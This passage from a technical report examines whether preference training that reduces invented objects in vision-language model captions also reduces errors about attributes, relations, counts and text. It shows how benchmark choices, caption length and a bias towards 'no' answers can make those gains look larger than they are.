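The trained models don't stop too soon, either. Lee lowered the score of the end-of-sequence token in RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR to make them write more. Before the captions began to hit the length limit, this recovered only 2 to 9% of the lost recall on CHAIR-500, and 94 to 96% of the added object mentions repeated a category that the caption had already named. Yet the base model's caption of the same image named nearly half of the real categories that these models missed, so the base model could evidently detect many of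 them.

### The gain that remains

At equal recall, when both models mention the same share of the real objects, RLAIF-V's CHAIRi is 3.4% and the base model's is 7.7%, so RLAIF-V still hallucinates objects at less than half the base model's rate. The stopping share is therefore not the fraction of the improvement that is fake.

Repeated mentions of real objects lower CHAIRi, and the trained models write longer captions at equal recall, so CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, is a useful second check. At about the same recall, RLAIF-V scores 14.8% against 22.4% for the base model. CHAIR-DPO also does better than the base model, at 14.0% against 18.6%, but CSR does not, at 21.0% against 20.0%. I therefore trust the remaining gains for RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO more than CSR's.

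RLAIF-V also has the strongest evidence that its gain depends on the image. Lee took the base model's captions and measured how much training changed the probability of each object word. RLAIF-V made words for invented objects about 1,000 times less likely (geometric mean) and words for real objects about 15 times less likely. Most of the difference between invented and real objects disappeared when Lee swapped in a different photograph. So RLAIF-V lowered the probability of naming objects in general, but lowered it much more for objects the image didn't support. The other three models showed no such dependence on the image.

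On AMBER, early stopping accounts for only 20% of RLAIF-V's gain, because coverage fell by just 1.8 points, from 51.8% to 50.0%. But the same model lost 12 points of recall on COCO images. It would thus be mostly right to say that CSR only names fewer objects, but wrong to say so of RLAIF-V on AMBER. The check has to use images and prompts close to the intended use.

Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from its numbers. Lee left out a fifth model, POVID, because its recall did not fall, so we can't use the study to estimate how often training lowers recall. (POVID's CHAIRi improved by only 0.72 points, and the share of its captions with an invented object rose.) The base model can also do better than the early-stopping curve. When asked for a brief description, it had a recall of 79.0% and a CHAIRi of 11.5%, against 13.2% for early stopping at the same recall, though the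 95% interval for that difference includes zero.

Work on other models and methods finds the same trade-off, with exceptions. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that change how a model generates text without training it. With LLaVA-NeXT, methods with lower CHAIRs also tended to have lower recall (a correlation of 0.73). CAAC was an exception, cutting CHAIRs from 33.0% to 30.0% while recall stayed at about 65%. Among trained models, *MCM-DPO* (2025) also reports fewer hallucinations without a loss of coverage. LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate on AMBER fell by 42.6% in relative terms, while object coverage was unchanged or slightly higher.

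### From captions to yes/no questions

A model can name fewer objects in its captions without getting better at judging whether an object is there. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in four ways, starting from preference pairs released by the HSA-DPO project. The share of Object HalBench responses with an invented object fell from 53.00% to between 36.00% and 40.33%. F1 on POPE's adversarial questions fell slightly, from 84.18% to between 83.87% and 83.91%, in three of the four versions. The version that scored 40.33% on Object HalBench has no valid F1.

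The trained models answered yes a little less often. With standard DPO, precision rose from 89.92% to 90.63% and recall fell from 79.13% to 78.07%. If the test used POPE's usual 3,000 adversarial questions, that is about 12 fewer wrong yes answers and 16 fewer correct ones. Alqahtani and colleagues did not repeat the runs with other random seeds, so the small drop in F1 may be noise. But noise would be unlikely to hide an improvement as large as the one in captions.

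Lee's POPE results are consistent with this. RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the base model across the three kinds of sampling, and its share of yes answers fell from 41–44% to 34–35%. Lee then adjusted how readily the base model answers yes until its share of yes answers matched each trained model's. For all four trained models, the adjusted base model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of the trained model's. Most of the change on POPE therefore came from how readily the models answer yes.

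Even for object existence, which these methods target, an improvement in captions does not necessarily carry over to questions, so it would be odd to assume that it carries over to colours or counts.

### What goes missing along with an object

Leaving a car out of a caption removes any errors about its colour, position and number, along with any correct details. This especially affects relations, because naming two objects instead of three cuts the number of pairs a caption can relate from three to one. Captions don't state every possible relation, but a model that names one fewer object in this way can easily make over a third fewer relation errors without getting any better at relations.

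*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports this kind of loss in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on long captions and then trained it by reinforcement learning, with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scoring each whole caption from 0 to 10. The model soon invented less, but its captions became shorter and left out more facts. On a public captioning benchmark, F1 fell from 44.1 to 31.1 for the number of objects, from 71.0 to 67.8 for colour, from 57.9 to 55.6 for spatial relations and from 95.4 to 91.5 for text. The losses were smaller when Gemini also saw a reference caption, with F1 for the number of objects falling to 37.0.

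The judge's instructions mentioned counts, relations, text and coverage, but required a heavier penalty for hallucination than for omission. Feedback that covers every kind of error can therefore still teach a model to say less. F1 combines accuracy with coverage, so these figures don't separate details the model got wrong from details it left out.

### Errors per caption and errors per claim

Whether training appears to reduce errors can depend on the denominator. Suppose annotators have listed 20 attributes of the objects in a photograph. Before training, the model's caption makes ten claims about these attributes, and three are wrong. After training, it makes six claims, and two are wrong. Errors fall from 15% to 10% of the listed attributes but rise from 30% to 33% of the claims made.

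| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute claims | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong claims, or errors per caption | 3 | 2 |
| Errors per claim | 30% | 33% |
| Share of the 20 attributes mentioned | 50% | 30% |
| Share of the 20 attributes described correctly | 35% | 20% |

Errors per caption fall by a third, but the error rate per claim rises from 30% to 33%, so a reader who relies on any one colour in the caption is slightly more likely to be misled. The rate rises because only one of the four claims the model dropped (25%) was wrong, compared with 30% of the original claims. In general, dropping claims raises the error rate whenever the dropped claims were wrong less often than the original claims as a whole.

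A comparison between models shows something similar. *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) scored ten models separately on how much of their output was correct (faithfulness) and how much of the image they described (coverage). Emu2 was the most cautious about objects, with 94.2% faithfulness and 14.1% coverage, against 72.1% and 24.7% for LLaVA-1.5. But on the colours and numbers of things other than people, Emu2 was right only 66.7% of the time, the second-lowest score of the ten, while LLaVA-1.5 was right 74.6% of the time. Emu2 had the highest faithfulness on people's clothing colours and numbers, at 54.3%, though its coverage was only 1.9%. The image sets were small (27 images for the first comparison), and the study compared different models rather than one model before and after training. Still, Emu2's scores show that a model can invent few objects and often get attributes wrong.

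The figure to report for each kind of error is therefore errors per checkable claim, together with coverage. A checkable claim is one that a person can mark right or wrong from the image. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, provide formulas that suit this purpose. They turn a long human caption into a checklist of single facts, and a language model marks each fact as correctly described, wrongly described or not mentioned in the caption under test. With $N_{\text{right}}$, $N_{\text{wrong}}$ and $N_{\text{absent}}$ as the numbers of facts in each group:

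$$\text{coverage} = \frac{N_{\text{right}} + N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{right}} + N_{\text{wrong}} + N_{\text{absent}}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{N_{\text{right}}}{N_{\text{right}} + N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The error rate per claim is 1 minus precision. CAPEval counts a fact as covered even if the caption gets it wrong, while VALOR-EVAL counts only correct matches, so the example above has two rows for coverage. The formulas should be applied separately to colours, relations, counts and text, because a single total would hide a rise in one category behind a fall in another.

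A checklist of true facts doesn't cover details the model invents, such as a bench that isn't there or peeling paint, so someone has to check those against the image. Vague wording also needs a rule, because a model can avoid a definite error by writing "red or orange". The judge in the claim-by-claim version of *ClaimDiff-RL* counts such hedging as an error when the image clearly shows the answer.

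A model can lower even its error rate per claim by leaving claims out. If all three wrong claims in the example had been among the four that the model dropped, the error rate would have fallen from 30% to 0, although the model might be no better at recognising colours. The drop in coverage would reveal the omissions. A further check is to compare the two captions only on objects that both mention, or to ask both models the same questions about the same objects, so that neither model's score can improve through its selection of what to describe.

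## Compare error types within the same trained model

Several benchmarks score each type of error separately and use fixed questions, so the model can't choose what to describe. Their results are easy to misread, mostly because some categories have very few questions and some test something other than what their names suggest.

RLAIF-V's 7B model, trained from LLaVA-1.5, shows why a single score isn't enough. Yu and colleagues tested it in several ways, and the improvement ranges from very large to small:

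| Test | What counts as an error | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | A description with an invented object | 54.5% | 10.5% | 81% |
| MMHal-Bench | An answer with a hallucination, as judged by GPT-4 | 63.5% | 32.3% | 49% |
| Human evaluation | An answer with an error of any kind | 67.1% | 44.5% | 34% |
| AMBER, yes/no part | A wrong yes or no | 26.5% | 23.2% | 12% |

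The AMBER row gives the fall in wrong answers, calculated from a rise in accuracy from 73.5% to 76.8%. The largest fall is on the one test that counts only invented objects. But the tests aren't directly comparable, and the last three mix object errors with other kinds.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, which has 96 open-ended questions, 12 for each of eight types: attributes, adversarial objects (the question presupposes something that isn't in the image), comparisons, counting, spatial relations, environment, holistic descriptions and other. It has no separate type for text in images. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6 by comparing it with a reference answer.

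The human evaluation reuses these 96 questions and adds 50 image descriptions from Object HalBench. The percentages correspond to 98 faulty answers out of 146 before training and 65 after. GPT-4 found 61 faulty answers to the 96 questions before training and 31 after. If the human judges had agreed with GPT-4 on all of those, descriptions with an error would have fallen from 37 to 34 out of 50. Descriptions would then have lost most of their invented objects but still contained some other mistake about as often as before. This is a guess, because GPT-4's comparisons on MMHal-Bench matched human judgement in only 85 of the 100 cases that Yu and colleagues checked.

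### What AMBER's yes/no questions measure

Wang and colleagues, who built AMBER, wrote one question template for each kind of error. The last column gives F1 for the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Type | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there a bench in this image? | 83.3% |
| Attribute: state | Is the bus red in this image? | 58.2% |
| Attribute: number | Are there two buses in this image? | 70.6% |
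| Attribute: action | Does the dog run in this image? | 82.1% |
| Relation | Is there direct contact between the bus and the bench in this image? | 65.6% |

There are 4,924 existence questions, 7,628 attribute questions and 1,664 relation questions, so over half of the overall score depends on attributes and only 12% on relations. "State" includes both colour and shape, so the state score may not reveal a problem with colour.

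AMBER calculates F1 for "no" answers. Precision is the share of the model's "no" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions whose correct answer is "no" that the model gets right. This matters when comparing error types because "no" is correct for every existence question, but for only half of the attribute questions and about 41% of the relation questions, judging by the accuracy, precision and recall that Wang and colleagues published. Overall, "no" is correct for about 66% of questions.

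A program that always answered "no" would score an F1 of 100% on existence, 67% on attributes and 58% on relations. Its overall F1 would be about 80%, higher than LLaVA-1.5's 74.7%. A rise in F1 may therefore mean only that training made the model more likely to answer "no".

Papers rarely publish the share of "no" answers on AMBER, but anyone can recover it from accuracy and F1. Let $A$ be the share of questions that the model answers with "no", $N$ the share whose correct answer is "no", $C$ the share where both hold, and $E$ the share of wrong answers. Then $F_1 = 2C/(A+N)$ and $E = A + N - 2C$, which together give

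$$A = \frac{E}{1 - F_1} - N$$

RLAIF-V 7B's F1 rose from 77.7% to 84.5% with training. With $N = 0.663$, its share of "no" answers rose from 0.265/0.223 − 0.663, or about 52%, to 0.232/0.155 − 0.663, or about 83%, well above the correct 66%. The same figures imply that the share of false statements it wrongly affirmed fell from about 30% to 5%, while the share of true statements it wrongly denied rose from about 19% to 60%.

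These estimates come from rounded scores and assume that Yu and colleagues computed F1 as AMBER defines it, but they fit Lee's finding that the same model became more likely to answer no on POPE. For this model, then, the 12% fall in wrong answers combines a large improvement on false statements with a large decline on true ones. For example, the model may be more likely than before to wrongly answer no when asked whether a blue bus is blue.

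Overall accuracy also doesn't show which error types improved. A gain of 3.3 points is about 470 more correct answers. LLaVA-1.5 got roughly 1,400 existence questions wrong in the original AMBER test, so improvement on existence questions alone could account for the whole gain.

The result looks better for RLAIF-V's 12B model, which started from OmniLMM and judged its own answers. Its share of "no" answers rose from about 62% to 66%, almost exactly the share of questions whose correct answer is "no". Wrong answers fell from 13.5% to 12.0%, a relative fall of 11%, while object hallucination on Object HalBench fell by 77%.

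### Counting the questions behind RLAIF-V's scores by type

Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark, RefoMB, and published its scores by category. It has 120 images with three instructions each, split into a development set of 99 instructions and a test set of 261. GPT-4 compares the model's answer with GPT-4V's answer to the same instruction, using a written description of the image (706 words on average). The trust score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins by having fewer hallucinations, so 50 means parity with GPT-4V. People agreed with 96 of the 100 GPT-4 verdicts that Yu and colleagues checked.

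A tie appears to count as half a win, because under that rule every 7B score on the test set converts to a whole or half number of questions. The last column gives the change in score as a number of questions.

| Category | Questions | Before | After | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception | 61 | 50.0 | 59.8 | +6 |
| Coarse perception | 50 | 31.0 | 46.0 | +7.5 |
| Creative generation | 33 | 22.7 | 39.4 | +5.5 |
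| Text reading | 28 | 33.9 | 37.5 | +1 |
| Relation reasoning | 38 | 36.8 | 39.5 | +1 |
| Attribute reasoning | 32 | 42.2 | 35.9 | −2 |
| Logical reasoning | 8 | 12.5 | 31.3 | +1.5 |
| Time series reasoning | 11 | 40.9 | 36.4 | −0.5 |

The model gained the equivalent of 20 wins, 19 of them in the two perception categories and creative generation. Text and relations each gained one win and attributes lost two, so these three categories together had no net gain.

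These categories are too small for that result to be strong evidence against transfer. If training had no effect, each question whose verdict changed would be equally likely to get better or worse. Six changes would then all go in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time, and five about 6% of the time, so six is the fewest same-direction changes that would pass the usual 5% threshold. A net change of one or two questions is well below that. By a standard calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an error rate from 30% to 20% requires about 290 questions of that type.

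The category names can also be misleading. Colour, material and shape belong to fine-grained perception, which also includes recognising objects and characters. Attribute reasoning covers inferring things such as an object's function, a person's identity or the style of an image. The drop in attribute reasoning from 42.2 to 35.9 is therefore not evidence that the model gets more colours wrong. The rise in fine-grained perception from 50.0 to 59.8 combines any change in colour errors with the change in object errors. Relation reasoning also includes relationships between people as well as positions.

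The development set gives a different picture for attributes. There the score rose from 29.2 to 38.5, but with only 12 questions that is a gain of about one. Combining both sets gives slightly steadier figures, which also allow a comparison with the 12B model:

| Category, both sets together | Questions | RLAIF-V 7B | RLAIF-V 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reading | 39 | 29 → 34 | 32 → 32 |
| Relation reasoning | 52 | 36 → 40 | 35 → 57 |
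| Attribute reasoning | 44 | 39 → 37 | 46 → 53 |

The relation result for the 12B model stands out. Its score rose from 35.5 to 56.6 on the test set, a gain of eight questions out of 38, and rose by a similar amount on the development set. Across both sets, a gain of about 11 wins out of 52 would be unlikely by chance. Text did not improve overall. Its score fell from 33.9 to 32.1 on the test set, a loss of half a question, and rose by about half a question on the development set.

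The same training recipe coincided with a clear improvement in relation answers for one base model and almost none for the other. The two runs used different base models and labellers, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. The 12B result also isn't clear evidence of transfer, because the labeller judged every kind of claim, including those about relations.

One further experiment offers slight evidence that invented objects can decrease without a visible gain on attributes, relations or text. Yu and colleagues had the trained 7B model write 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one ranked highest by the preferences the model had learned in training. The share of responses with invented objects on Object HalBench fell again, from 10.5% to 6.8%. On the RefoMB test set, the overall trust score rose from 44.4 to 48.7, but the text and relation scores each fell by the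 equivalent of half a question, and the attribute score rose by the same amount.

Because GPT-4 counts hallucinations per answer rather than per claim, a shorter or vaguer answer can score higher on trust. RefoMB's second score, which also counts helpfulness, is a partial check on this. For the 7B model on text questions, that score fell from 19.6 to 17.9 while trust rose. The drop is again equivalent to half a question, but it doesn't support the idea that the model reads text better.

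### HSA-DPO improved most on existence and number

Xiao and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 before and after HSA-DPO on each of AMBER's question types. F1 rose for existence, attributes as a whole, state, number, action and relation. It rose most for existence and number, and only a little for relation and action. The paper charts these results without exact values, so readers can rank the improvements but can't calculate the relative falls in error.

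Xiao and colleagues suggest that the results are weak because their preference data contained few relationship errors, a class in which they include actions, and because such errors are harder to correct than object errors. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them separately. Retraining with more relation pairs and the same total amount of data would do so.

Actions also had less room to improve, since LLaVA-1.5-7B already did well on them in the original AMBER test. That doesn't explain the result for relations, where the model started much lower.

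The model improved on number questions even though the feedback had no label for counting errors. This may not be transfer from objects to counts. Xiao and colleagues treat number as a kind of object error, so their detector may have caught wrong counts under that label. The model may also have become more likely to answer no, which would raise F1 on both number and existence questions. Separate accuracies for true and false statements would show whether the model counts better or just answers no more often.

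### HALVA and HA-DPO on three tests

Most papers on hallucination training publish scores by error type on at most one benchmark. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports them on three benchmarks, both for HALVA, the method it introduces, and for HA-DPO.

HALVA trains on pairs of descriptions that differ only in certain phrases. Gemini writes a correct description, and the researchers replace some of its details with wrong ones. For example, "a young man in a white shirt" becomes "a young woman in a black dress". The loss compares only the probabilities of the changed phrases, and a second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The changes include colours and actions as well as objects, so better attribute scores wouldn't come from training on objects alone. In HA-DPO, which is closer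 to ordinary AI feedback, GPT-4 corrects the model's own descriptions.

The third test comes from MME, a broad benchmark. *Socratic Questioning* (2025) describes it as having 14 subtasks, including text reading. Papers on hallucination often leave out text reading and use only four subtasks (existence, count, position and colour), each worth 200 points.

| Test and type | LLaVA-1.5-7B | HA-DPO | HALVA |
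|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER existence (F1) | 83.3 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| AMBER attribute (F1) | 64.6 | 66.1 | 77.1 |
| AMBER relation (F1) | 65.6 | 68.8 | 63.1 |
| MME existence (of 200) | 190.0 | 190.0 | 190.0 |
| MME count (of 200) | 155.0 | 133.3 | 165.0 |
| MME position (of 200) | 133.3 | 136.7 | 135.0 |
| MME colour (of 200) | 170.0 | 158.3 | 175.0 |
| MMHal-Bench attribute (0–6) | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.78 |
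| MMHal-Bench counting (0–6) | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| MMHal-Bench spatial relation (0–6) | 2.36 | 2.22 | 3.03 |

F1 on the existence questions converts to an error rate. Every "no" is correct, so precision is always 100% and recall is F1/(2 − F1). The rate at which HALVA said absent objects were present fell from about 29% to 13%, a relative fall of 56%, and HA-DPO's fell to about 21%, a relative fall of roughly 25%.

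For the other error types, the tests differ even on whether a model improved or got worse. On AMBER, HALVA improved on attributes and got worse on relations, but on MMHal-Bench it got worse on attributes and improved on relations. HA-DPO improved on attributes on both AMBER and MMHal-Bench but lost points on colour and count on MME. Running only one of these tests could therefore give a clear but wrong answer.

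Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since MMHal-Bench tests positions rather than direct contact. The size of the tests also matters. MME's four tests have 60 questions each, 240 in total, so an average question is worth 3.3 points. HALVA's gains are about three questions on count, one or two on colour and less than one on position. HA-DPO's loss on count is larger, at six or seven questions. By Sarkar and colleagues' significance test, neither HALVA's gain nor HA-DPO's loss on the four tests together is statistically significant.

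MMHal-Bench is weaker still, with only 12 questions per type. Raising two answers from a rating of 2 to 6 would produce HALVA's entire gain on spatial relations. Sarkar and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and reported the spread, which was 0.21 for that score. This spread measures how much GPT-4's ratings vary between runs, not how much the score would change with 12 other questions.

AMBER has thousands of attribute questions, so HALVA's gain there, from 64.6% to 77.1%, is far too large to be sampling noise. (The paper's main text gives 80.0%, but its detailed results give 77.1%.) HALVA's score is also well above the 67% that a model would get by always answering no. HA-DPO's 66.1% is slightly below that level, and answering no more often could explain it. Sarkar and colleagues also found attribute gains on two larger models, from 70.2% to 81.4% and from 77.8% to 82.6%. Relations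 improved on both, from 45.0% to 73.5% and from 66.7% to 75.9%, so the 7B model's loss on relations looks like an exception.

HALVA's F1 gain on AMBER depended on the 1,510 yes/no questions in its training data, which also included about 20,000 altered descriptions. When Sarkar and colleagues trained the 7B model on all the descriptions without the questions, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 43.6%. But F1 on AMBER was 74.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 74.7%, and the total on the four MME tests did not change. Adding the questions raised F1 to 83.4%.

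This suggests that the answers improved mainly because of training on questions, and that reducing invented objects in captions did not by itself improve them. But a run with only part of the descriptions and no yes/no questions reached 79.8%, so the experiment is noisy. It also has only a single AMBER score, so it can't show whether attributes and relations followed the same pattern as existence.

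HALVA and HA-DPO both reduced invented objects, but neither made the 7B model better at reading text in images. Sarkar and colleagues report that its accuracy on TextVQA was 58.3% before training, 58.2% after HALVA and 56.7% after HA-DPO. The drop after HA-DPO was statistically significant.

### Results on other base models

Most of these comparisons use LLaVA-1.5, so the pattern may not hold for other models. *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains four base models with a method called HD-DPO. GPT-4V labels each faulty sentence in a description with one or more of six error types (object, attribute, position, action, number and miscellaneous, which includes misread text) and corrects it. Training gives more weight to preference pairs with severe errors. The results below are relative reductions in the error rate, calculated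 from the published scores.

| Base model | Captions with an invented object (CHAIRs) | Hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench | Wrong yes/no answers on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91% | 29% | 27% |
| Qwen-VL | 74% | 25% | 3% |
| InstructBLIP | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 46% | 9% | 12% |

Object hallucination in captions fell far more than errors on the broader tests for all four models, as it did for RLAIF-V, even though the feedback covered attributes, positions and counts. The newest of the four, InternLM-XComposer2, dates from 2024 and started with much lower error rates, so it had less room to improve. Its 9% relative reduction on MMHal-Bench is about three answers out of 96.

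We still can't tell from the table how much each type of error improved. Xu and colleagues report only total scores for AMBER and MMHal-Bench. They also don't report coverage for the captions, so some of the fall in invented objects may come from naming fewer objects. All the training data consisted of descriptions, which may be another reason the gains on questions are smaller.

Hallucination rates before training also vary between papers, even for what should be the same model. On MMHal-Bench, Yu and colleagues measured a rate of 63.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, Xu and colleagues measured 58%, and Sarkar and colleagues measured 54 to 56%. This gap is as large as some of the improvements these papers report, so comparing a "before" score from one paper with an "after" score from another is not a reliable way to measure improvement.

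Xu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 on one type of error at a time, with 1,000 examples of each. This is close to a direct test of transfer, although it mostly measures how training on other errors affects object errors, the reverse of this report's question. Training on object errors lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 47.3% to 36.7%. Training on attribute errors lowered it almost as much, to 37.7%, while training on number errors lowered it to 40.7% and training on position errors to 42.0%.

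Correcting one type of error can therefore coincide with a fall in another, but the cause is less clear. A description chosen because it gives a wrong colour may also contain an invented object, in which case the correction removes both and the training isn't limited to attributes. The model may also have become more cautious in general. Training on object errors lowered wrong answers on AMBER from 27.7% to 26.5%, but that total includes questions about whether objects exist, so it doesn't show whether other errors fell. The experiment would answer that if each of the six trained models had a separate score for each type of error.

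### Multiple-choice questions avoid the bias towards "no"

*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces CompHall, a newer benchmark that avoids some of the problems with yes/no questions. It separately scores spatial relations, attributes, counting and part–whole relations, such as a man and his trousers. Each question has one correct option and two wrong ones, so a model can't raise its score by tending to answer no, and random guessing gets about 33%.

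Each question requires more than naming the object, and one of its two wrong options is closer to the truth than the other. For a photograph of three buses, the closer option might be two and the further one five. For a position, the closer option is the opposite direction, such as left when the answer is right, and the further one uses another axis, such as above.

The wrong options a model picks also show what training changed. If its wrong answers are closer to the correct ones than before, its rough judgements have improved, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. But a model that still picks "left" for "right" as often as before hasn't improved at that distinction, even if it now hallucinates fewer objects.

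## Test colours, materials and other attributes, and invented details

An attribute test has to use objects that are in the image and that the model recognises, so that it tests only the attribute. For example, if a model doesn't recognise the bus in a photograph, its answer about the bus's colour is no evidence of how well it judges colours.

Some questions about attributes actually test whether a model notices that an object is missing. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) ask about properties of absent objects, such as the logo on a baseball cap when the photograph shows no cap. The right response is that there is no cap. On one set of these questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected the false assumption only 6.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 64.8%, without extra training. Training against invented objects might well improve these scores, so they should be kept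 separate from scores for attributes of objects that are present.

The wording must also identify the object without giving away the property. *LIRA* (2025) looks for a human description that omits the colour, such as "front guy", and then asks "Is the front guy in black?"

The false property has to contradict the image clearly. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B whether objects were steel when annotators had marked them as not steel, and the model answered yes 45.5% of the time. But the object was visibly metallic in 18 of the 20 wrong answers, and removing those 18 errors lowered the rate to 4.5%. The same check left the rates for rubber (44.4%) and paper (41.9%) unchanged.

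### Match every true question with a false one

For a blue bus, a matched pair is "Is the bus blue?" and "Is the bus red?" The false question catches a model that accepts a wrong colour, and the true one catches a model that denies the right colour. Suppose someone asks such a pair about each of 100 objects, and compares the original model with two possible results of training:

| | Before training | After: says "no" more often | After: judges colour better |
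|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to the false colour | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| "No" to the true colour | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong answers out of 200 | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Objects with both answers right | 50 | 50 | 65 |

The last row assumes that the model never gets both questions about an object wrong. Counting only the false questions, both trained models make 43% fewer errors, but one of them has only replaced those errors with errors on the true questions.

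Zhang and colleagues show how large this effect can be without any training. They left Qwen2.5-VL-3B unchanged but used its bias towards yes or no on a blank image to adjust the rule that turns its scores into answers. Wrong yes answers fell from 33.8% to 22.2% of the 1,690 colour questions whose correct answer was no. The published accuracy figures imply that wrong no answers rose from about 16% to 28% of the 1,302 colour questions whose correct answer was yes, so total errors fell by only about 5%. A preference-trained model can therefore wrongly affirm a third fewer colours without getting better at telling colours apart.

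Counting a pair as correct only when both answers are right gives no credit to a model that always says no, but a general shift towards "no" can still raise the score. If a model starts with 40 wrong yeses and 5 wrong noes across 100 pairs, with at most one error per pair, the shift might change these to 25 and 10, which raises the number of correct pairs from 55 to 65.

Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can run a stricter check by testing, for each object, whether "yes" is more probable for the true question than for the false one. A uniform lean towards "no" lowers both probabilities but doesn't change which is higher. Without access to probabilities, one can ask "Is the bus blue or red?" and then repeat it with the colours swapped.

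### Attribute scores before and after preference training

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than HSA-DPO, introduces a large benchmark of matched questions. A typical question asks whether the model can see a black and orange cat. One of the five options is "yes", and the other four are "no" followed by a description of something else. In the false version, one attribute is wrong, and the correct option is "no" followed by the true description. The model must answer both versions correctly, which random guessing achieves 4% of the time.

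The attribute part has 1,669 pairs on CompreCap images, which people annotated with objects and their properties, and about 14,300 on DOCCI images, which have long human captions. In a small check with 20 questions per part, people got 92.5% of the attribute pairs right on CompreCap and 95% on DOCCI.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues then trained four models with DPO on 40,000 to 160,000 preference pairs. A language model made the pairs by taking phrases from long captions and changing one detail in each to create a false version. No labeller compared the models' own answers with the images. The table gives the percentage of question pairs that each model got right before and after training.

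| Model | Objects (CompreCap) | Attributes (CompreCap) | Attributes (DOCCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 25.3 → 48.4 | 13.0 → 38.4 | 12.3 → 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2 → 71.4 | 62.5 → 67.0 | 47.5 → 52.2 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 75.0 → 77.1 | 72.5 → 78.9 | 54.3 → 60.1 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 74.5 → 80.0 | 68.1 → 78.9 | 55.9 → 65.0 |

Attributes clearly improved on all four models, including fairly recent ones. The training data contained false attributes, though, so these gains aren't transfer. A further experiment is more useful here. Xiao, Kim and colleagues trained InternVL-3.5-8B separately on each type of pair, with 160,000 pairs every time:

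| Training pairs | Objects | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| Objects only | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| Attributes only | 71.3 | 76.7 |
| Relations only | 69.2 | 73.0 |
| All types | 76.5 | 78.3 |

Training on object pairs alone reduced failures by 18% on objects and 16% on attributes. This is unusually direct evidence of transfer, because the instructions for extracting object phrases specified plain names without adjectives, so the training should have contained few colours or materials. The attribute score rose by 4.5 points, or about 75 question pairs, which is more than sampling noise would normally produce. Practice with the question format probably doesn't explain the gain either, because relation pairs used the same templates and raised the attribute score by only 1.1 points.

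Part of the gain could still come from models becoming more likely to reject false questions. Xiao, Kim and colleagues suggest that the training teaches a "more general rejection pattern". In a related multiple-choice test, they found that models accepted false descriptions much more often than they denied true ones. When errors are skewed this way, a shift towards "no" also raises paired scores.

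The result also concerns answering questions rather than writing captions. Training InternVL-3.5-14B on all types of pair reduced the share of its AMBER captions containing a hallucination only slightly, from 57.6% to 54.4%. A model trained on judgements of long descriptions may behave differently from one trained to correct false questions.

RLAIF-V has no such before-and-after comparison. Its 12B model got 62.2% of object pairs and 39.6% of attribute pairs right on CompreCap, but Xiao, Kim and colleagues didn't test its base model, OmniLMM, on these questions. They did test both models on NaturalBench, where a model must answer a whole group of questions correctly. The score fell from 26.9% to 19.4% after training, but NaturalBench mixes several skills, so the drop may have nothing to do with attributes.

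### Check long descriptions claim by claim

A single false detail is harder for a model to reject when true details surround it. Xiao, Kim and colleagues found that InternVL-3.5-14B correctly answered no to about 80% of questions that named one absent object, but to only about 20% of questions that described several objects with their attributes and relations and got one detail wrong.

Long descriptions contain many such details, and nobody can write a question in advance for every brand name, smile, striped shirt or cup on a background table that a model might invent. *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model calls two phones "cell phone", while a trained version identifies a BlackBerry and a flip phone. CHAIR doesn't measure this difference.

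Claim-by-claim scoring can assess such details because it judges each statement separately, as RLAIF-V does for its feedback. FaithScore (2023) is an early measure of this kind. DCScore, a newer one by Ye and colleagues, adds a detailed human description as a reference. A language model splits the caption into claims and looks for each one in the reference, and GPT-4o checks each claim against the image.

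Let $N$ be the number of claims in the caption, $T$ the number that are correct, $M$ the number of correct claims that also appear in the reference, and $R$ the number of facts in the reference. If every claim that matches the reference is correct, DCScore's two parts are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T}{N} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{T}{R + T - M}$$

Suppose a caption makes 10 claims, of which 8 are correct, and 5 of those 8 are among the 20 facts in the reference. Precision is 8/10, or 80%. Coverage is 8/23, or 35%, because the three correct claims missing from the reference are added to its 20 facts. A measure that relied only on the reference would count those three claims as errors and give a precision of 50%.

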